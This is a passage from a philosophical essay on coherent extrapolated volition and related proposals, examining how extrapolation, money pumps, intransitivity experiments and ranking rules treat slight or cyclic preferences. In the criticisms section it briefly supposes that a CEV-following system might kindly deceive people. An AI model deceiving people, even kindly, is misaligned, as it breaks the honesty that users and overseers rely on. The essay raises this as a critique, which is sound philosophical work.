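On these figures, the minority ties with the majority only when both discounts apply. Other figures would give other results, but the passage treats weakness and muddle as separate faults. Thinking harder might clear up a muddle, but someone who has thought very hard about tea and coffee may still only slightly prefer tea. A preference is not muddled just because it is slight, so it is a mistake to apply both discounts to one that is slight but not muddled.

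Muddle also matters only on the question being decided. Yudkowsky's definition of coherence requires wishes to be unmuddled and unspread *in the domain of agreement*, so a person with muddled preferences about bananas should lose no influence over flood defences.

Slight preferences carry the most weight when many people share them, because coherence rises with the number who actively agree. Shared preferences are also easier to predict across a population than in one person. Yudkowsky imagines a system that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, even if it could not predict any individual's answer nearly so well. Slight preferences that only a few people hold carry less weight. He thinks most of the fine detail of individual minds may only add to spread, or may not agree with other people's wishes closely enough to matter.

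### Blocking is easier than demanding

Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot begin to understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this justifies encouraging people now to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The example illustrates a general rule that steering humanity into a narrow range of futures takes much wider agreement than keeping it out of one. Distance, muddle and spread all weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no". A future self whom nobody today could understand should still be able to shout "stop", but should find it much harder to get people to do a particular thing.

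Coherent extrapolated volition protects a small present preference when the threat to it is a demand from a distant extrapolated self. A woman who slightly dislikes cheesecake is fairly safe from her distant self's enthusiasm for it, because that distance removes most of the weight from a demand that she eat it. She is safer still if her extrapolated self shares the dislike and someone proposes to make cheesecake compulsory, because she is then saying no to something very specific.

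If Dennis's distant future self were horrified by instant coffee, and enough other people's future selves agreed, their "no" would count for more than an equally strong "yes". Ruling out something as narrow as instant coffee also takes little agreement. Yudkowsky says that a person's present whim counts for something in their extrapolated volition, but that a future self's predictable horror may outweigh it.

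The rule also needs a way to tell a "yes" from a "no". Suppose the clock on a town's church has run four minutes slow since the 1950s, and most residents mildly prefer it that way. Their preference is a "no" to repairing the clock, but it is also a "yes" to a specific future in which somebody winds the clock every week, because otherwise it will stop. Whether a slight preference gets the easier treatment depends on what counts as leaving things alone, and Yudkowsky does not settle that.

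He partly withdrew these rules before he had finished the document. He came to think that if every change required a compromise, people might never get rid of the programmers' early mistakes, because even ending that requirement would take a compromise. So he moved the rules about coherence and influence out of the core of the proposal. They might return to the core if they did not get in the way, but a strong enough majority might be able to rewrite the whole system. This change could greatly weaken slight preferences, which might block a narrow action but could hardly stop a large majority from abolishing the rule that let them do so.

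He also thinks a limit on interference would make for a pleasant world, but he would leave it out of the initial system. Under this limit, the system would choose a few universal background rules rather than optimise every detail of people's lives. The man who wants his grandmother's poem at the New Year's dinner would then probably get it, because nobody would be interfering with his dinner, even though his wish would have had no influence on the rules.

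### Four residents and a high street

Suppose a town uses the scheme to decide whether to close its high street to cars. Amira uses a wheelchair and strongly wants the street closed. Nothing else she wants conflicts with this, so her wish counts in full. Colin slightly wants it closed because he likes quiet. He is clear about this, so his wish loses weight only for being slight. It should still count for something, because Yudkowsky calls these variables quantitative and names no threshold below which a wish is ignored.

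Maureen will be furious if the cars stay, because of the fumes, and nearly as furious if they go, because she parks outside the baker's. Tom will grumble a little either way. His preference is slight and muddled, so it should count least of the four.

That leaves Maureen and Colin, whom the scheme does not rank. If her preference has a strength of 10 and his a strength of 1, hers counts for more only if it keeps more than a tenth of its weight after the discount for muddle. Yudkowsky says that muddle weakens opposition but doesn't say by how much.

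It is unclear what the discount applies to. Suppose Maureen's fury would be 10 if the cars stayed and 9 if they went. One could start from 10 and discount that for muddle, or one could say that she has only a net preference of 1 for closing the street. In the second case, the muddle has already made her strong preference slight, and discounting it again would count the same fault twice. The same doubt applies to the 60% in Yudkowsky's passage, whose preference may be minor partly because it is muddled.

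Ruth's preferences about flats are a harder case still, because dropping any one of the three would clear up the muddle. If the whole subject of flats counts as muddled, all three may lose the same share of their weight, which leaves her slight preference as strong relative to the other two as before. If the muddle is assigned to whichever preference she would lose least by dropping, her slight preference loses more of the little weight it had. The 2004 proposal doesn't settle which reading is correct.

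When spread and muddle grow too great, the system must not guess. Yudkowsky says that a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and if its wishes as a whole are too chaotic, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

He would first allow a small search, in which the system could vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders of evaluation. It should not try every conceivable method until one produces agreement. Even this small search may be slightly biased against minor dissent, because if people's tastes differ when extrapolated a short distance but match when extrapolated further, the system will extrapolate further.

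Yudkowsky also doesn't say whether muddle over trivial things adds as much chaos as muddle over important ones. If it does, a few billion people who would be mildly annoyed whether or not they had a banana could stop the system from acting at all. Presumably the system should leave such minor choices to the people themselves and still act on other matters.

### How a wish to be kinder could end badly

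Yudkowsky uses distance to limit the influence of strange future selves, but a person might become very different through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described such a case in a 2013 LessWrong post called *Mahatma Armstrong*.

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
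2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans, and somewhat more altruistic towards animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 notices that sentience has no clear definition, and extends his concern to everything alive.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that life has no clear boundary either (viruses are a problem), and decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and beauty.
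6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in anything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He sees no reason to defer to Armstrong 7 merely because Armstrong 7's values grew out of his own. Under torture he could probably accept any values, and he would not defer to those. He therefore wants his initial values to dominate in a large conflict.

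The wish that starts all this could be quite modest. Armstrong 1 wants to be somewhat kinder, and by the end almost nothing remains of whatever else he cared about. So extrapolation can enlarge a small preference as well as erase one, and the enlarged preference may do far more damage. (Chains of slight preferences can cause similar trouble without any change of values.)

Yudkowsky's grades of distance do not fit the case well. The distance is not short, because Armstrong 1 would not readily agree with Armstrong 7, and it is not long, because he understands Armstrong 7 well enough to be appalled. That leaves medium distance, which covers wishes that come to seem obvious after enough argument. Armstrong 7 may well find his conclusion obvious, but Armstrong 1 is worried about exactly that. The asymmetry between blocking and demanding protects Armstrong 1 better, because destroying all life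 and arranging the leftovers is a very specific positive demand, and everyone else would block it if one person's distant self made it.

Yudkowsky already responded to worries of this kind in his 2004 document. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He is sure that something about even a very good future would horrify people today, so their horror alone doesn't show that the extrapolation has gone wrong. He does consider a safeguard called the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no, and the answer to the rocks would presumably be no.

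Several commenters on Armstrong's post looked for the mistake inside the sequence. One pointed out that "value all worthwhile things" just means "value all valuable things", and that a cleverer Armstrong should be more likely to notice the circularity. Another said that a blurred boundary around sentience doesn't make all living things equally sentient. I think both are right about this sequence, but Armstrong offered it only to illustrate what might happen, and another sequence might have better arguments.

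The commenter who noticed the circle also thought CEV already included a safeguard, in which the starting self has to approve each step. Armstrong 2 would argue his case to Armstrong 1, and the process would go on to Armstrong 3 only if Armstrong 1 accepted it. Armstrong 1 has to give the approval every time, because each Armstrong is already content to become the next one and so approval by the immediate predecessor would never stop the process.

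In a stricter version, the AI treats each change of values as an action, works out everything the change would lead to, and refuses to make it if the person as he is now would object to the result. Armstrong could then not become even slightly kinder if that would eventually lead to stasis. The commenter who suggested this acknowledged that a profound racist would never accept a version of his values without the racism, and so would never improve. Someone else compared this to an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights on the grounds that women would be next.

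The procedure can't distinguish Armstrong from the racist, because both reject what their later selves would think. Someone has to judge whether the later values are better, and CEV relies on extrapolation to make such judgements. The same commenter suggested a compromise: allow only two or three steps at first, then let the resulting self change the limit. The number is arbitrary, but two steps would take Armstrong as far as equal concern for all sentient creatures and stop well before the conclusion about rocks.

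These safeguards do little to protect slight preferences. Armstrong wants to keep his initial values when they conflict greatly with his later self's. If his later self has lost interest in crosswords, the conflict is small, and his rule does not apply.

### Staying close to what people want now

Ben Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) proposes an alternative that leaves out most of the extrapolation. Goertzel changes Yudkowsky's example, in which Fred wants to kill Steve, so that Fred wants to marry Susie instead. Fred turns out to want her because she reminds him of his mother, and an extrapolated Fred would reject the marriage. Goertzel says he would be extremely wary of any being that overruled him on such grounds. He thinks that growing past one's illusions is part of being human, and that Fred should get to do it himself.

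Goertzel would instead search for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- logical consistency
- compactness, meaning roughly that it has a short description
- average similarity to the sets of goals and beliefs that people have now
- the amount of evidence for its beliefs

Because people contradict themselves, making the result more consistent can make it less similar to their present views. Goertzel leaves open how to weigh consistency against similarity, along with much else, and regards this as an advantage. He suspects that CEV would have just as many free parameters if anyone specified it in detail, and that one of them could determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

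One setting is the kind of average. Suppose ten neighbours need a common set of rules for a shared garden. Under plan X, nine of them end up 1 unit away from their present views and the tenth ends up 9 units away. Under plan Y, everyone ends up 2 units away. A *p*th-power average of the distances is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With *p* = 1, plan X scores 1.8 and plan Y scores 2, so X is closer to what people want. With *p* = 2, X scores 3 and Y still scores 2, so Y is closer. The nine neighbours' slight preference for X therefore prevails when *p* = 1, but the tenth neighbour's strong objection outweighs it when *p* = 2. Yudkowsky's 60% and 10% are in a similar position. In a comment on Goertzel's post, Ed Porter asked him to say more about how much each goal matters to people, since it often seems fair for a minority's very important desire to outweigh a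 majority's less important one.

Favoring compact descriptions works against local preferences. "Read the poem aloud at the New Year's dinner" lengthens the description of what the man wants to cover one evening a year, while "Serve food on warm plates" adds no more length and covers every meal. A search that rewards short descriptions is therefore more likely to drop the preference about the poem, however strongly he feels about it, unless the measure of similarity gives his feelings a lot of weight.

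Goertzel also ran experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system, in which he started from inconsistent beliefs and repeatedly replaced one belief with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes he ended up very far from the original set, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to it. He reports no figures and concedes that this is not quite what CEV does. But the result suggests that the kind of drift Armstrong describes can happen without bad arguments, because a series of sensible local repairs can miss a nearby consistent view. Searching over whole sets at once should preserve more small preferences, since each change makes a set less similar to the original and so counts against it.

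Goertzel admits that staying close to present views means keeping more of their flaws. He suggests counting only the views that people have in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude those they have in a rage. He renamed the idea in 2012 because readers had confused aggregation with averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he had in mind a "conceptual blend" of different values and perspectives. That may suit large values better than small ones, because somebody who blends two outlooks into an elegant whole can easily leave out slight preferences that would have some effect on an average.

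### Criticisms from 2026

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". Under CEV, the right answer is always what humanity would want, so nobody can check an answer without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would hold AI systems to a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness because, they argue, almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. They add that CEV already presupposes accuracy and competence, since it is defined by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The two proposals could conflict over honesty. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, a system that followed CEV would deceive people in a way the minimum standard forbids.

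This approach is good for most small preferences. When a preference doesn't violate the floor, Kazeev and Phan want systems to adapt to people's actual habits, such as how they write dates and what they eat, with no need to extrapolate. But if satisfying a taste for flattery takes dishonesty, the system would refuse it whether the taste is slight or strong, because strength doesn't affect whether a preference violates the floor.

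However, Kazeev and Phan still rely on some idealisation, since they defend the floor partly as what people aspire to on reflection rather than what they reward in the moment. When a person's aspirations conflict, somebody still has to decide which to act on.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing, but they do not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. They argue that what makes a life good varies with culture, circumstances and a person's own development, and that people should keep control of their own goals. A user may authorise a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, but nobody should define or enforce those goals for her. On this view, her slight preference for another biscuit gives way to her wish to eat less sugar only if she has asked for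 that help. This works for someone who knows which of her goals come first, but if Ruth authorised a system to follow her considered preferences about the three flats, it would still have no ranking to follow.

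## Whether preferences that run in a circle have a consistent version

No transitive ranking keeps every preference in a cycle, so none can respect all of Ruth's preferences.

1. A person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. Take any transitive ranking that keeps the first two preferences, so that A is above B and B is above C.
3. Transitivity then puts A above C.
4. She prefers C to A, so the ranking reverses her third preference.

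The argument works the same way from any two of the preferences. There are six ways to rank three options without ties. Three of them reverse one of Ruth's preferences, and the other three reverse two. So if extrapolation has to end in a full ranking, it has to overrule at least one of her preferences. The proof doesn't use the strength of her preferences, so it doesn't help decide which one to overrule. The three rankings that reverse only one preference are equally close consistent versions of her preferences, and it is unclear what would make any of them hers.

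A ranking with gaps does only a little better. If it keeps Ruth's two strong preferences, transitivity puts the river flat above the station flat, which reverses her slight preference. To avoid reversing any of the three preferences, a transitive ranking has to drop at least two. A weaker condition, *acyclicity*, forbids only circles. An acyclic set of preferences could keep both strong ones and leave the station and river flats unranked, so that Ruth's slight preference would be lost but not reversed.

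The number of cycles is a poor guide to how many preferences have to change. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who compares shapes numbered from 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, she has one cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If she instead prefers 0 to 101, she has a hundred. In both cases, giving up the exception restores consistency. If she keeps it, she need give up only one other preference in the first case, but at least a hundred in the second, one for each number in between. So the number of other preferences she must give up to keep a preference about a single pair depends on where the pair sits among everything else she prefers.

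### Paying to go round in circles

The usual argument that Ruth has a reason to change her preferences is that acting on them can lose her money. Suppose she has a reservation on the station flat, and a letting agent offers to alter it. She pays £30 to switch to the courtyard flat, which she strongly prefers, and another £30 to switch to the river flat. Then she pays £1 to switch back to the station flat for its kitchen. She now has her original reservation and £61 less, and she is ready to make the same switches again.

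Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The agent earns only £1 a lap from her slight preference, but the pump would stop without it, just as it would without either of her strong preferences. The pump is therefore no more help than the proof in deciding which preference she should drop.

It also works less well on someone who expects it. If Ruth knows that the agent will make these three offers and then stop, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would trade the river flat for the station flat, so accepting the second offer would leave her in the station flat with £61 gone. She would rather keep the courtyard flat, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up £30 poorer in a flat she thinks is well worth the extra £30. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in a 2022 book on money pumps, gives arguments meant to apply even to people who know every offer in advance.

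Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that being money-pumped gives anyone a reason to change their preferences. Ruth lost £61 over three swaps, but she considered each one an improvement worth the price. It is unclear why the loss should count against her preferences if the improvements don't count in their favour.

Grace's example is a creature that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can repeatedly swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1 without minding, so it implicitly values all sums of money equally. The inconsistency extends to anything money can buy, so a loaf worth $2 is worth both one apple and two. Such a creature can judge that becoming more coherent would be an improvement, but it can equally judge that becoming less coherent would be. Grace grants that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent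 between everything, and that they tend to become more coherent over time. She would like to know why, and she isn't sure that incoherence always extends to everything.

Ruth's case gives at least a partial answer. She presumably minds when she sees the total, so she prefers the station flat with the £61 to the same flat without it. This adds a fourth preference to the circle. Grace is right that logic gives no more reason to keep this preference than the other three. But Ruth would find it very hard to stop caring whether she loses £61 for nothing, and fairly easy to care less about a kitchen. The money pump is persuasive because it brings in a preference that almost nobody would give up, so its force depends on some preferences being firmer than others. A creature that cared as little about money as about anything else could ignore it.

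The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a larger claim, often made by writers on AI safety, that certain theorems prove an agent will sometimes act against its own interests unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, establishes that a utility function represents someone's preferences between lotteries, meaning that she prefers whichever has the higher expected utility, if and only if those preferences meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity. The theorem is not about exploitation. Money pumps are, but they are arguments rather than theorems, and one can deny their assumptions.

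Thornley attacks an assumption about gaps in preferences. Suppose a man cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album. If he were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make him choose it. If the dollar makes no difference, he has a gap in his preferences. A trader might then get him to exchange the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. But his preferences don't require him to accept both trades. He can adopt a policy of never choosing an option he likes less than one he has already turned down. Thornley argues that if people with gaps have transitive strict preferences and can foresee the trades, this policy makes them immune to such money pumps and never requires them to act against a preference.

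The policy works less well for Ruth. Once she had given up the station flat, it would forbid her to take the river flat, because she slightly prefers the station flat for its kitchen. She would be stuck in the dark courtyard flat, even though she strongly prefers the river flat. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's pump for transitivity assumes complete preferences, and concludes that the pumps have not established transitivity either. This is a good reply for people whose preferences have gaps, but Ruth has a preference between every pair of flats.

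Cyclic preferences may also be faulty even if nobody ever offers Ruth a trade. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, proposes that a set of attitudes is irrational if they cannot all succeed and this is transparent to the person who has them. What counts as success depends on what a preference is. If a preference rests on a judgement that one option has more of some quality than another, it succeeds only if that judgement is true. Ruth's preferences meet this condition, since her judgements about light, quiet and kitchens are all true. They clash only if each is a judgement about which flat is better overall, and only if "better overall" is transitive, which Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny.

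Fink's other kind of preference is a conditional intention. Ruth intends that if she takes either the river flat or the courtyard flat, it will be the river flat, and she has a matching intention for each of the other pairs. She breaks one of these intentions whichever flat she takes, and can avoid this only by taking none. This seems to be the better diagnosis of her trouble, since it fits a person who has to live somewhere and has made no mistake about the flats.

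### Maurice stays at home

Broome thinks that some apparent cycles come only from careless descriptions. His example in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering in the Alps, Maurice prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

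Maurice can reply that "staying at home" covers two options. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely restful, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. With four options, his preferences form a ranking:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down the mountains

He has not given up any preference, however slight. If all three holidays are available, staying at home would presumably mean turning down the mountains, so the ranking suggests he should go to Rome. Transitivity does commit him to a new preference, for the way of staying at home ranked first over the one ranked last. He can never choose directly between those two, but if he is worried about cowardice he has good reason to prefer the first.

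But anyone can do this with any cycle. Ruth could treat the river flat as one option when the alternative is the courtyard flat and as another when the alternative is the station flat, and do the same for the other two flats. She would then have six options and three preferences. No option would appear in more than one preference, so her preferences could not form a cycle and transitivity would not constrain them. If people may always redescribe their options like this, no preferences can violate transitivity.

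Ruth would also have kept her preferences, but they would no longer help her choose. With all three flats on the market, her options would be the river flat *when both others are available* and two more of the same kind, and none of her preferences is about those. Any method of extrapolation that resolved cycles by splitting options without limit would preserve every small preference but give no recommendations.

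Broome proposes counting two options as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice plausibly counts as such a difference, at least for someone who cares about courage. The availability of a different flat does not, because the river flat is equally loud either way. So Maurice's preferences are consistent and Ruth's are not. This proposal creates a problem for anyone who thinks that a person's good depends only on what she wants, because applying transitivity now requires a view about which preferences are reasonable, and that view has to come from somewhere other than her preferences.

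Broome's test does little to protect slight preferences as a class. A slight preference survives redescription if it responds to a real difference between two ways of getting the same thing. A man who mildly prefers to take the last biscuit when nobody else wants it, and mildly prefers to go without when somebody does, has no inconsistency to repair. Taking a biscuit that somebody else wants is rude, and that difference matters however slight his preferences are.

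### Trying to reason one's way out

Suppose Ruth accepts that her options are just the three flats and that she must give up at least one of her preferences. In "Reasoning with Preferences" (2006), Broome asks whether people can make their preferences rational by reasoning. Ruth could conclude that she ought to prefer the river flat to the station flat and still not prefer it. Broome is interested in whether she could reason directly from some of her preferences to another, much as she reasons from some beliefs to another.

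Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, formalize Broome's theory. They represent a person's mind as a set of attitudes. A reasoning rule consists of premise attitudes and a conclusion attitude. If the person has all the premise attitudes, applying the rule adds the conclusion attitude to the set. For example, a transitivity rule would add "prefers A to C" to the mind of anyone who prefers A to B and B to C.

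This works well for a person who has never compared A with C. For Ruth, it makes matters worse.

| Ruth reasons from | She comes to prefer | She already prefers |
|---|---|---|
| river over courtyard, courtyard over station | river over station | station over river |
| courtyard over station, station over river | courtyard over river | river over courtyard |
| station over river, river over courtyard | station over courtyard | courtyard over station |

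She now prefers every flat to every other flat. If she keeps adding preferences that follow from the ones she has, she will also prefer each flat to itself. Her preferences will then be transitive, but she will have six preferences between different flats instead of three, and each will contradict another.

Dietrich and colleagues prove that, on Broome's account, no set of reasoning rules can guarantee that a person is free of cycles, because reasoning can add attitudes but never remove them. The rule against cycles forbids having certain attitudes together, so a person who breaks it has to lose one. Transitivity instead requires anyone with certain attitudes to have another as well, which reasoning is well suited to supply.

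They also find that reasoning is bad at filling gaps in preferences. A person might adopt the rule "always come to prefer X to Y", which gives her a view on X and Y. But if she already prefers Y to Z and Z to X, the new preference completes a cycle. Extrapolation that tries to give someone a view on every pair of options, one pair at a time, can therefore create an inconsistency that a later step has to remove.

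Reasoning might still remove a preference indirectly, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways. Ruth might reason away the grounds for a preference, which then fades by itself. She might form a new preference that conflicts with an old one and keeps it from being renewed. Or a preference she has consciously worked out might crowd out one she had never thought about.

Each of these could remove her slight preference. If she works out from her two strong preferences that she should prefer the river flat to the station flat, that conclusion may well displace a vague liking for a kitchen. But she could also start from the kitchen and her wish for quiet, conclude that the courtyard flat beats the river flat, and find that she likes the river less than she did. A weak liking probably fades more easily than a strong one, but that is a guess about psychology, and the model doesn't include the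 strength of preferences.

The philosopher Alex Worsnip, whose view Fink discusses, goes further than Broome in one respect. He thinks a combination of attitudes is incoherent because people are disposed to give up at least one of them when they notice they have them all. If he is right, Ruth should find it hard to keep her circular preferences once she notices them. Fink objects that some incoherent states survive being noticed, since people can knowingly fail to intend what they think they ought to do. Worsnip replies that the disposition can be weak. Either way, his account doesn't determine which preference Ruth would give up.

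### Whether anyone really has cyclic preferences

Ruth is invented, and real people's preferences might hardly ever run in a circle. The classic evidence that they do is an experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) that used five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each one after that raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to overlook.

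Tversky expected people to ignore the small change in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the bigger prize. The difference in probability between the first and last gambles is too big to miss, so he expected people to choose the last. Anyone who makes both kinds of choice has preferences that run in a circle.

Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Since people often vary their choices, he counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, and for five of them the violations were statistically significant at the 5% level. All the violations ran in the direction he had predicted.

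One participant chose the first gamble over the third 14 times out of 20, the third over the last 12 times, and the last over the first 17 times. If the share of choices measures strength, the weakest preference in this circle is for the third gamble over the last. But strength is hard to judge from choices, because people can choose consistently even when the choice makes almost no difference to them. The same person chose the first gamble over the second 15 times out of 20, although the second was worth only about 12 cents more on average.

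The size of the steps mattered too. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles and counted how many showed the cyclical pattern. With the original gambles, 13 did. The number fell to six when he doubled the steps in probability, and to eight when he instead cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10. This fits his explanation that the cycle depends on people neglecting individually small differences. One participant described neglecting such differences in an interview afterwards. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. After Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

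Regenwetter and colleagues argue that such results do not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. In their example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two places to meet. Two thirds of the time she prefers the alumni centre to the library, two thirds of the time she prefers the library to the coffee shop, and two thirds of the time she prefers the coffee shop to the alumni centre. By Tversky's standard, her preferences are intransitive. But she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. On any one day, she ranks the three places consistently, by distance.

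They therefore use a different test, which allows a person's ranking to change from one choice to the next but requires it to be transitive every time. Write $P_{xy}$ for the share of choices in which she picks *x* over *y*. She must prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* at the same time on at least $P_{xy}+P_{yz}-1$ of occasions, and on each of those occasions she must prefer *x* to *z*. So

$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1.$$

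Jim's adviser scores ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓, exactly 1, so she passes. Another student's adviser picks the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90%, and the first over the third 70%. He scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7, or 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices, even though they look far more orderly than hers.

Tversky's participant with the 14, 12 and 17 choices scores 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit of 1. But with 20 choices for each pair, the standard error of that score is about 0.17 if the choices were independent, so an excess of 0.15 could easily be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's data and many other sets of human and animal choices, they found about as many violations as a test with a 5% error rate would produce by mistake.

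Later experiments also cast doubt on Tversky's result. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave his gambles to hundreds of people and found very few who repeated an intransitive pattern. *Risky decision making* (2016) notes that other attempts did not replicate his pattern either, and that a mixture of transitive patterns could have produced his data.

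So the evidence that people have stable cycles, at least about small gambles, is weak. But this doesn't show that nobody has them. If someone's choices pass the test, transitive rankings that change *could* explain them, but so might something else. Gambles with two features are also very different from flats, careers or countries to live in. And a person may change her ranking for reasons that look much like Ruth's, attending to light on one occasion and noise on another.

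If most apparent cycles are really changes of mind, the problem for extrapolation is how to combine several consistent rankings into one. Jim's adviser has a consistent ranking on Monday, another on Wednesday and a third on Friday, so none of them needs repair. But combining them by going with the majority of days would bring the cycle back, for the same reason that majority votes among three people can run in a circle. A slight preference might also hold on every day of the week, in which case it is no less settled than a strong one.

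Preference reversal, another well-known result, has two possible explanations, only one of which involves intransitive preferences. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003) reports that in experiments people quite often choose the gamble that they value less highly. For example, a woman might price a long shot at £9 and a safer gamble at £7, and then choose the safer one. If her prices express her preferences, she prefers the long shot to £8, £8 to the safer gamble, and the safer gamble to the long shot, which is a cycle. But perhaps asking for a price makes people think about the size of the prize, and asking for a choice makes them think about the odds. Each way of asking could then reveal a consistent ranking, and the mistake would be to assume that both reveal the same one.

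### What people do when someone points out the inconsistency

Anyone extrapolating Ruth's preferences would want to know how people respond when shown that their choices conflict. The early evidence was discouraging for defenders of rational choice theory, but it concerned *independence* rather than transitivity. Independence is the condition that a preference between two gambles should not depend on outcomes that both would produce with the same probability. In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people choices in which violations of independence are common, showed them arguments for and against the condition, and let them reconsider. Most of those who had violated it stuck to their choices.

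People who keep violating independence may be stubborn, or they may have considered the condition and rejected it, as many philosophers and economists have. Their violations don't show that they would also keep cyclic preferences, because they may find transitivity much more compelling.

Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball studied a wider range of conditions in "Reconsidering Risk Aversion" (2020). They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They then showed the students where their choices were inconsistent, breaking each conflict into simple steps, and asked them to reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with every condition of expected utility theory except one related to regret. The students had nothing at stake, and some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the questions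 were meant to test.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes. In the main experiment of "When Choices Are Mistakes" (2022), participants first chose which general rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave the conflict alone. Many people endorsed the rules and revised their choices to fit them. This is better evidence that people want to be consistent than if they had changed their answers under gentle pressure, because they had picked the rules themselves and had money at stake.

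Even so, a participant who breaks transitivity has several ways to repair her choices, just as Ruth has. She might give up her weakest preference because she loses least that way, but she might also change the choice she made last, or the one the experimenter happened to put at the top of the screen. The overall rates of revision in these experiments are compatible with any of these, so they neither support nor undermine the claim that people usually remove a cycle by dropping the weakest preference. To test that claim, an experimenter would have to measure the strength of each preference before mentioning the cycle, perhaps by asking how much the participant would pay to swap, and then record which choice she changed.

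## Methods for making preferences consistent, and what each does to the smallest

Economists and statisticians have several rules for turning inconsistent preferences into a ranking, though they designed some of them for other purposes, such as ranking films from viewers' scores. To compare these rules, suppose Ruth prefers the river flat to the courtyard flat by 5, the courtyard flat to the station flat by 5, and the station flat to the river flat by 1. These numbers are only rough measures of how strong each preference is.

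### Changing as little as possible

*Kemeny's rule*, from the theory of voting, picks the ranking that reverses the fewest pairwise preferences. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, express it as a sum of squares. For each pair of options, let $Y_{xy}$ be 1 if the person prefers *x* to *y* and −1 if she prefers *y* to *x*, and let $X_{xy}$ be 1 or −1 in the same way for a proposed ranking. The rule picks the ranking that minimises

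$$\sum (X_{xy}-Y_{xy})^2.$$

Each pair on which the ranking agrees with the person adds 0 to the sum, and each pair on which it disagrees adds 4, so the ranking with the fewest reversals has the smallest sum.

Every preference goes into this formula as 1 or −1, so the strengths of Ruth's preferences make no difference and three rankings tie. An obvious change is to add up the strengths of the reversed preferences instead of counting how many are reversed.

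| Ranking | Number reversed | Strength reversed |
|---|---|---|
| River, courtyard, station | 1 | 1 |
| Courtyard, station, river | 1 | 5 |
| Station, river, courtyard | 1 | 5 |
| River, station, courtyard | 2 | 6 |
| Courtyard, river, station | 2 | 6 |
| Station, courtyard, river | 2 | 10 |

The amended rule keeps both strong preferences and reverses the slight one. In any circle of three, it reverses whichever preference is weakest.

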